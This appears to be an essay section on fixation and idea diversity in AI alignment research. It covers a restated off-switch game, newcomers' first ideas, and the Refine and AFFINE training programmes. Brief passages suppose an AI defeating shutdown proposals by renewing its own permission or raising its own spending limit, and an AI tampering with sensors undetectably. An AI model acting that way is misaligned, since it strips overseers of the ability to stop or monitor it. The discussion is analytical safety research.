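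Moreno and colleagues compared two creativity techniques, WordTree and SCAMPER. In WordTree, designers replace the main verbs in a problem with more general and more specific ones, then look for analogies among the results. In SCAMPER, they follow a list of prompts, such as "combine" and "eliminate", to change their existing ideas. WordTree reduced fixation and made ideas more novel. SCAMPER increased novelty even more without reducing fixation, which shows that the two can change independently.

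The review set out to examine the benefits of overcoming fixation, so it reasonably excluded studies in which fixation was beneficial. As a result, its 53 studies cannot show how often defixation does harm by moving people away from a familiar approach that would have worked better.

Some alignment problems, such as finding a proof within a fixed model of shutdown, have a right answer that anyone can check. Others, such as choosing which model to study or designing a way to stop a real system, are open-ended. Fixation on a frame mainly affects the open-ended work, where the evidence that defixation techniques work is weaker. A group that tried one of these techniques would need to measure the quality of its proposals as well as their variety.

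### The off-switch game without a switch

The following exercise illustrates restatement on a toy problem. It is not evidence that restatement reduces fixation, because it has no control group and someone who already knows the proposals can reach them by working backwards.

People want an off switch because it can prevent harm, so the purpose behind the off-switch game could be stated as "a harmful activity stops in time". This wording leaves out the switch, the robot and the human, so it drops the game's assumption that there is one of each. It also raises several questions whose answers are built into the game.

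| Question | Proposal | Where it is already known |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the activity stop? | Permission runs out unless someone renews it | Trains that brake when the driver releases a handle; proposals for agents whose goals expire |
| What makes the activity stop? | A limit on spending or computing power cuts in automatically | Electrical fuses; Conitzer's sandboxes also lead to shutdown without a human decision |
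| Who can stop it? | Any one of several people | Factories where any worker can halt the production line; the original off-switch paper suggested adding a second human |
| What exactly stops? | People withdraw access to one tool and leave the system running | Ordinary computer security |
| What state does it stop in? | The system first reaches a safe state, as a car pulls over | Industrial machinery; a robot with separate pause and destroy buttons is a related idea |
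| How much time is there? | Actions take effect after a delay, and people can cancel them until then | Delayed bank payments; Nayebi's agent, which tries to avoid irreversible effects, has a similar aim |

None of these proposals is new, and most closely resemble existing ideas in alignment research. The restatement puts them on the same list as the off switch, so a researcher can compare them. Someone who knew only the off-switch game might not see them as answers to the same question.

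The restatement also omits the robot's incentives, which the game was designed to examine. A capable system with a reason to keep working might renew its own permission, raise its own spending limit or do the damage before anyone noticed. Researchers who know the off-switch game would see this weakness immediately and could ask whether the system would gain by defeating each proposal. The restatement is therefore more useful for finding proposals, and the original game for testing them.

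The new sentence also changes what counts as success. The action in the earlier worked example is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. If the human never makes a mistake but responds only half the time, the designer has to decide what happens when the human doesn't respond.

| If nobody responds | Average value | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The action goes ahead | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 4.4 | 20% |
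| The action does not go ahead | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 0% |

The action should go ahead under the game's standard of average value, but not under the standard of stopping harm in time. If the possible harm were −20 instead of −8, letting the action go ahead would be worth only 2 on average, and both standards would favour stopping. The restated purpose does not count the good an action might do, so a system that never did anything would satisfy it perfectly. A researcher who adopted it as the new standard problem would be replacing one frame with another.

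## Newcomers' first ideas and an incubator for new approaches

Researchers who train newcomers to alignment report that people who barely know the canonical toy problems do not arrive with more varied ideas. This counts against the view that those problems are what narrows alignment research. Some of these researchers have run programmes meant to produce more varied approaches. All the evidence is testimony from organisers, participants and forum commenters. Nobody has compared people who attended a programme with similar people who did not.

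### What newcomers propose

In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*, John Wentworth (2022) writes that, in his experience, what people new to alignment tend to suggest first depends on their background.

| Background | Usual first idea |
|---|---|
| Machine learning | Train an AI to help align AI, for example by interpreting another model's internals, criticising its plans or designing an aligned system |
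| Little knowledge of the standard arguments | Train an AI on human feedback, or keep fixing problems until they go away |
| Theory, or older kinds of AI | Have the AI infer what people want from what they do |

Wentworth guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning propose some form of training an AI to help. This was his personal impression, and he did not count cases.

He was responding to a suggestion that funders should support almost everyone who wants to try alignment research, much as venture capitalists back many start-ups hoping that a few succeed. That strategy works best when the ideas succeed or fail independently. Suppose a funder backs 100 people, each with an idea that has a 2% chance of working. If the ideas are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%. If 75 of the people share one idea, the funder has backed only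 26 different ideas, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.98<sup>26</sup>, or about 41%.

Toy problems can hardly explain the ideas of someone who has never studied them, so Wentworth's observation is evidence against the canon causing the field's narrowness, though it is consistent with fixation from other sources. People who train models for a living propose training a model, which looks like the effect of professional knowledge in the experiments on experts. Taking the toy problems off the reading list would not change that knowledge.

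Newcomers with a background in theory often reinvent inverse reinforcement learning or its cooperative version, the framework behind the off-switch game. Wentworth's own first idea was similar, and he traces it to notes from about 2016 and 2017. If people can arrive at the game's framing on their own, the game may not be why later papers keep that framing. However, Wentworth does not say how many of these newcomers had already read about the framework.

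Some knowledge of the canon may even help. Wentworth recalls that people started from worse ideas before the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky's early essays on rationality and AI.

### Bad ideas or whole research areas

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied under the post that using AI to help align AI was not a bad idea at all. He thought the newcomers' suggestions were reasonable directions but called them "entire research topics unto themselves" rather than ideas for solving alignment. Another commenter, Nicholas Kross, said much the same about his own early proposals.

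Hubinger's reply also changes what the 75% figure means, because newcomers who choose the same broad topic may still do varied work within it. For example, interpreting a model's internals and training a model to criticise plans require different methods.

Since 2022 the idea of handing the alignment of superintelligence to weaker AI systems has moved to the centre of the field. The organisers of AFFINE, a 2026 alignment seminar, are sceptical of it but call it "a default outcome as things are standing". They also acknowledge how capable these systems have become, quoting the alignment theorist Abram Demski, who found that with Claude 4.8 he could keep making progress in a way he could not before. They report that Claude Fable is much better still at technical mathematics.

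The organisers have two objections that apply even if the systems prove trustworthy. The first is that people find it hard to judge intellectual work they could not do themselves. The second is that AI systems are better at well-defined problems with checkable answers than at deciding how to frame a problem, so the organisers expect progress to depend on people who understand what the problem is. The idea has done well as a research programme, but nobody yet knows whether it will work for systems far more capable than people. Its popularity is weak evidence that it will, because some of the newcomers who favoured it in 2022 presumably now work in the field.

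Other commenters worried that researchers dismiss ideas too quickly. Moridinamael suggested that the field might reject proposals because they aren't guaranteed to work and, if no proposal is, end up with a collection of underdeveloped ideas. Wentworth answered that a counterexample usually represents a broad class of failures. He wrote that newcomers often object that the particular failure is unlikely, but that a new technology is bound to bring surprises, so a plan that any surprise can defeat will fail.

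Quintin Pope replied that people reason badly without experiments, and that the field's grounds for dismissing ideas are often wrong. Wentworth thought most people should still ignore an idea that looks unlikely to work, as long as one or two keep studying it. In Zollman's model of shared results, a few stubborn researchers protect a community in the same way. But someone has to fund such researchers, and Wentworth's post does not explain how a funder would choose which unlikely ideas to support.

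### Training people to criticise their own plans

Wentworth estimated that most newcomers take about five years to get from their first idea to plausibly useful work. His remedy was to have them look for flaws in their own plans, either with the propose-and-refute method from the diamond vault report or in a group of peers who argue with each other. He thought a second or third approach in reserve helped, since people give up a plan more easily when they have something else to try. He also thought that philosophers progressed unusually fast and that people absorbed in the technical details of one approach progressed more slowly.

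In summer 2022 he tried this with about a dozen people at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers. They criticised each other's plans in teams, and most changed direction several times. They also spent three days learning to imagine what Wentworth or Yudkowsky would say about an idea, which he called training a "shoulder" advisor. He estimated that the summer had saved the typical participant about three years.

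Wentworth designed the training and also judged the results by how mature the participants' project ideas seemed to him, so a participant who had simply adopted his views might have scored well. When asked how another programme could measure progress, he suggested looking at how often people switch projects, but participants could all switch to the same few topics.

Jan Kulveit had a related concern about the imaginary advisors. He suspected that alignment research had suffered because too many people carried a "shoulder Eliezer" that pushed them into a crude version of Yudkowsky's view of the problem. Wentworth replied that he had chosen the exercise to keep his views separate from the participants' own. When he disagreed with a participant, they might answer that their imaginary John had said the same thing. He admitted that this was not quite direct evidence. Kulveit was worried about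 how people frame the problem, and two people can disagree about a plan while sharing every assumption in that frame.

Radford Neal pointed out that a mentor's reason for rejecting an idea might be mistaken. He thought a newcomer would find it easier to challenge a dismissal in a paper than one from a mentor in conversation. Wentworth said he gave little feedback on the substance of people's ideas for this reason, and preferred them to practise on their peers. *Leveling Up* (Orpheus16, 2023) introduces a collection of advice with similar encouragement from Demski, who hopes newcomers will help solve the problem instead of just following directions or reading what others have written.

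### Refine's attempt to produce new approaches

Adam Shimi thought mentoring was part of the problem. In 2022 he set up Refine, a three-month research incubator at the AI safety company Conjecture, to help conceptual researchers develop their own approaches. Conceptual researchers work on how to understand the alignment problem rather than on experiments with existing models.

In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), Shimi argues that most training relied on established researchers, so newcomers absorbed their mentors' assumptions along with their knowledge and then found it hard to see the problem differently. Shimi adds that false requirements, such as reading all the earlier literature or mastering advanced mathematics, put people off, and that anyone who started alone would struggle to get feedback.

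This seems to conflict with Wentworth's account, in which newcomers converge before anyone has trained them. Both could be right, because a mentor may talk a newcomer out of one common idea and still pass on the assumptions behind another.

Shimi looked first for resourcefulness, then for unusual ideas and ways of thinking, and only then for an understanding of alignment. The five participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment independently, and one was fairly new to it.

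Before the programme, participants read five posts by researchers with different views of the problem. They then spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how people can gain knowledge about alignment. For the remaining ten weeks they repeatedly proposed an idea, discussed its assumptions and limits with Shimi, and either developed it or wrote it up and moved on. Shimi acted as a generalist mentor with no research agenda to pass on. Five established researchers agreed to assess at least some of the results. Two of them, Wentworth and Hubinger, had also written posts on the reading list, so the programme was not entirely independent of the field's existing ways of framing the problem.

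### Why Refine ended after one cohort

Refine's first cohort was also its last. Shimi's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) reports what the five participants were doing a few weeks after it finished:

- Two were pursuing their own research, but not in ways radically different from established approaches.
- One was still developing an approach.
- One had found a neglected way to help the field grow.
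- One felt unready to work on alignment directly.

Shimi had wanted researchers with radically different agendas, and by that standard scored the programme zero out of five. The participants did publish about 25 forum posts, and several established researchers said the participants had come to understand the alignment problem deeply, though some feedback was negative. All five participants said Refine had been more useful than what they would have done otherwise, but they were guessing about the alternative, and the engineers in the peanut-sheller experiment were poor judges of what had helped them.

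Shimi blamed the result partly on recruitment. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) and for the rationalist community around LessWrong. The applicants were alike in many ways, and he had no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought that every participant needed to get better at something that independent work requires, such as generating ideas or coping with the emotional and financial strain.

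Shimi would also have begun Refine with a tour of current research and exercises in finding holes in models of alignment. This would have saved mentors from translating each idea into terms relevant to the problem, but it would also have shown participants more of the field's existing frames at the start, which Refine had tried to avoid. He had come to think that people need a detailed understanding of the problem before they can produce useful new approaches to it.

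He stopped mostly because of priorities. A second cohort would have needed much more effort, MATS was expanding and was open to some of Refine's ideas, and he thought his research team at Conjecture was doing more neglected work. He had also begun to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, because it leaves the next generation to work out what solving alignment requires. He wanted to tackle that question himself.

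In a later forum discussion, someone who had talked to Shimi about Refine said it was a bit harsh to judge the programme only by whether it produced wholly new directions. This person argued that even a programme that did everything right would rarely produce one, that its most common success would be a variation on an existing approach, and that three months was clearly too short. The small number of participants supports this argument. If each of five participants had a 10% chance of finding a new direction, there would be a 59% chance that none of them did. If each had a 30% chance, there would still be a 17% chance that none did.

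Refine therefore shows little about whether an incubator can diversify a field. Its clearest lesson is that a programme looking for unconventional thinkers is likely to get people who have read the same things if it recruits in the usual places. One senior researcher from another discipline, commenting on Wentworth's 2022 post, proposed inviting established experts from distant fields to small workshops and pairing the most promising with alignment researchers. The commenter acknowledged a personal stake, having looked for such an opportunity without success.

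### AFFINE's month without deadlines

AFFINE ran its first seminar near Prague from 28 April to 28 May 2026. Its organisers believe that alignment still lacks the concepts to state its central problems properly. They also believe that funders and training programmes want visible results within months, and that the only reliable way to produce these in an unsettled field is to accept an existing frame too early. They therefore didn't ask participants for any results.

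| | Refine | AFFINE |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Three months | One month |
| Participants | 5 | 30 |
| Goal | New research agendas | New ways to frame the problem |
| Main source of guidance | One generalist mentor | Other participants, with talks and advice from mentors |
| Expected output | Regular write-ups | None |
| Organisers' verdict | Missed its target | Succeeded, though they cannot measure the main goal |

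At first the participants did not believe that nobody would judge their output, and they tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. The AFFINE organisers responded by telling them plainly that they were there for ambitious theory, not experiments or anything they could make significant headway on in a month. This removed the pressure to produce papers, but it also gave participants a frame by directing them towards theory and ruling out experiments.

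Participants used an app to list topics they could explain to one another. The organisers think that teaching forces people to rebuild their own understanding, and that learning from peers leaves more room to explore than following one mentor. Peer teaching only partly addresses Shimi's concern about inherited assumptions, because most participants had a scientific or technical background and the app also collected shared reading. The mentors included well-known alignment theorists and Linsefors, one of Refine's five participants.

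On average, participants rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 out of 10 and their willingness to recommend it at 9.1. The organisers advise against relying on these numbers. They say they cannot measure how freely people thought, and point instead to how often participants refilled the whiteboards. Full whiteboards are no better evidence of a new frame than high ratings, and a month later it was too early to expect a new frame anyway.

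AFFINE has scheduled a second seminar for January and wants to run a longer fellowship. *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, a fundraising page for the first seminar, had already proposed 11 further months of support. A longer programme would address the complaint that Refine was too short. Its organisers could also test whether it widens people's thinking by choosing at random among equally qualified applicants, then comparing the later work of accepted and rejected applicants.

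### Selection for tractable work

By December 2024 Wentworth had become more pessimistic. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the essay with the imaginary newcomers Alice and Bob, he argued that the field fills with tractable work because the people who choose it keep their funding. He thought AI companies add to this because their leaders adopt whichever theory of alignment is most compatible with racing to build powerful AI.

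He did not think selection explained everything, and added a third newcomer, Carol, who works on the diamond vault problem. Carol realises that an AI might tamper with its sensors so well that nobody could detect it, and wonders whether a solution could avoid relying on the sensors. She sees no way to begin, flinches and returns to something easier. She then justifies the switch, perhaps by adding an assumption that simplifies the problem.

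Carol has just seen the harder question when she turns away from it, so she is not yet fixated. She may become fixated later if she forgets why she added the assumption and begins to treat it as part of the problem. In that case, she would have created the toy problem to avoid the harder question, and the toy problem would then contribute to her fixation.

In 2022, Wentworth thought that one summer of training had saved newcomers about three years, but he later wrote that nothing could replace years of technical study. He wanted to recruit people who had roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist and could borrow tools from other subjects, and to let them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

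The essay assumes that most researchers are avoiding the hard problems, and it links to other posts for the argument. It also predicts that anyone Wentworth argues out of one justification will find another. On this account, a researcher with a good reason for choosing a tractable problem would look the same as one making excuses.

Several replies disputed the facts or the diagnosis. Wentworth had blamed recruitment through effective altruism groups at universities, but someone familiar with admissions at MATS replied that undergraduates made up only about 20% of participants in the last four or so programmes. Another critic noted that theorists disagree about what the hard problems are. This critic argued that staying too long with an unproductive approach had probably done as much damage as choosing easy problems, which would mean that people who prided themselves on facing the hard problem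 could themselves be fixated.

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, compared Wentworth to the critics who once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching. Many academics saw early language models as an amusement, yet those models led to very capable systems. Gao argued that most work in any field is poor and that a few people make progress anyway. In the exchange that followed, Wentworth said that interpretability research would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seemed to have. This is a large concession, because interpretability was the biggest topic in Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers.

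One commenter held almost the opposite view, that the field's worst mistake was spending too long on theory before experimenting with real models. Some of that theory assumed unlimited computing power or a sharp boundary between an agent and the world, and the commenter thought these simplifications did not fit modern AI. Another replied that machine learning relies on similar idealisations, and that alignment theorists had done more than most to study what happens when the boundary breaks down.

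Gietelink Oldenziel, another of Refine's participants, had helped organise ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth praised as an exception. He shared some of Wentworth's concerns but rejected the blanket dismissal, and defended research on interpretability and on using AI to supervise AI.

The discussion also included an example of shared bad news narrowing the range of approaches people pursue. A researcher whom the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had once supported recalled that MIRI pioneered the mathematical theory of agents and then all but declared defeat, and that many people concluded any similar approach was doomed. If so, MIRI's discouraging verdict had much the same effect as the misleading results in Zollman's model, and people abandoned a whole family of approaches without testing each one.
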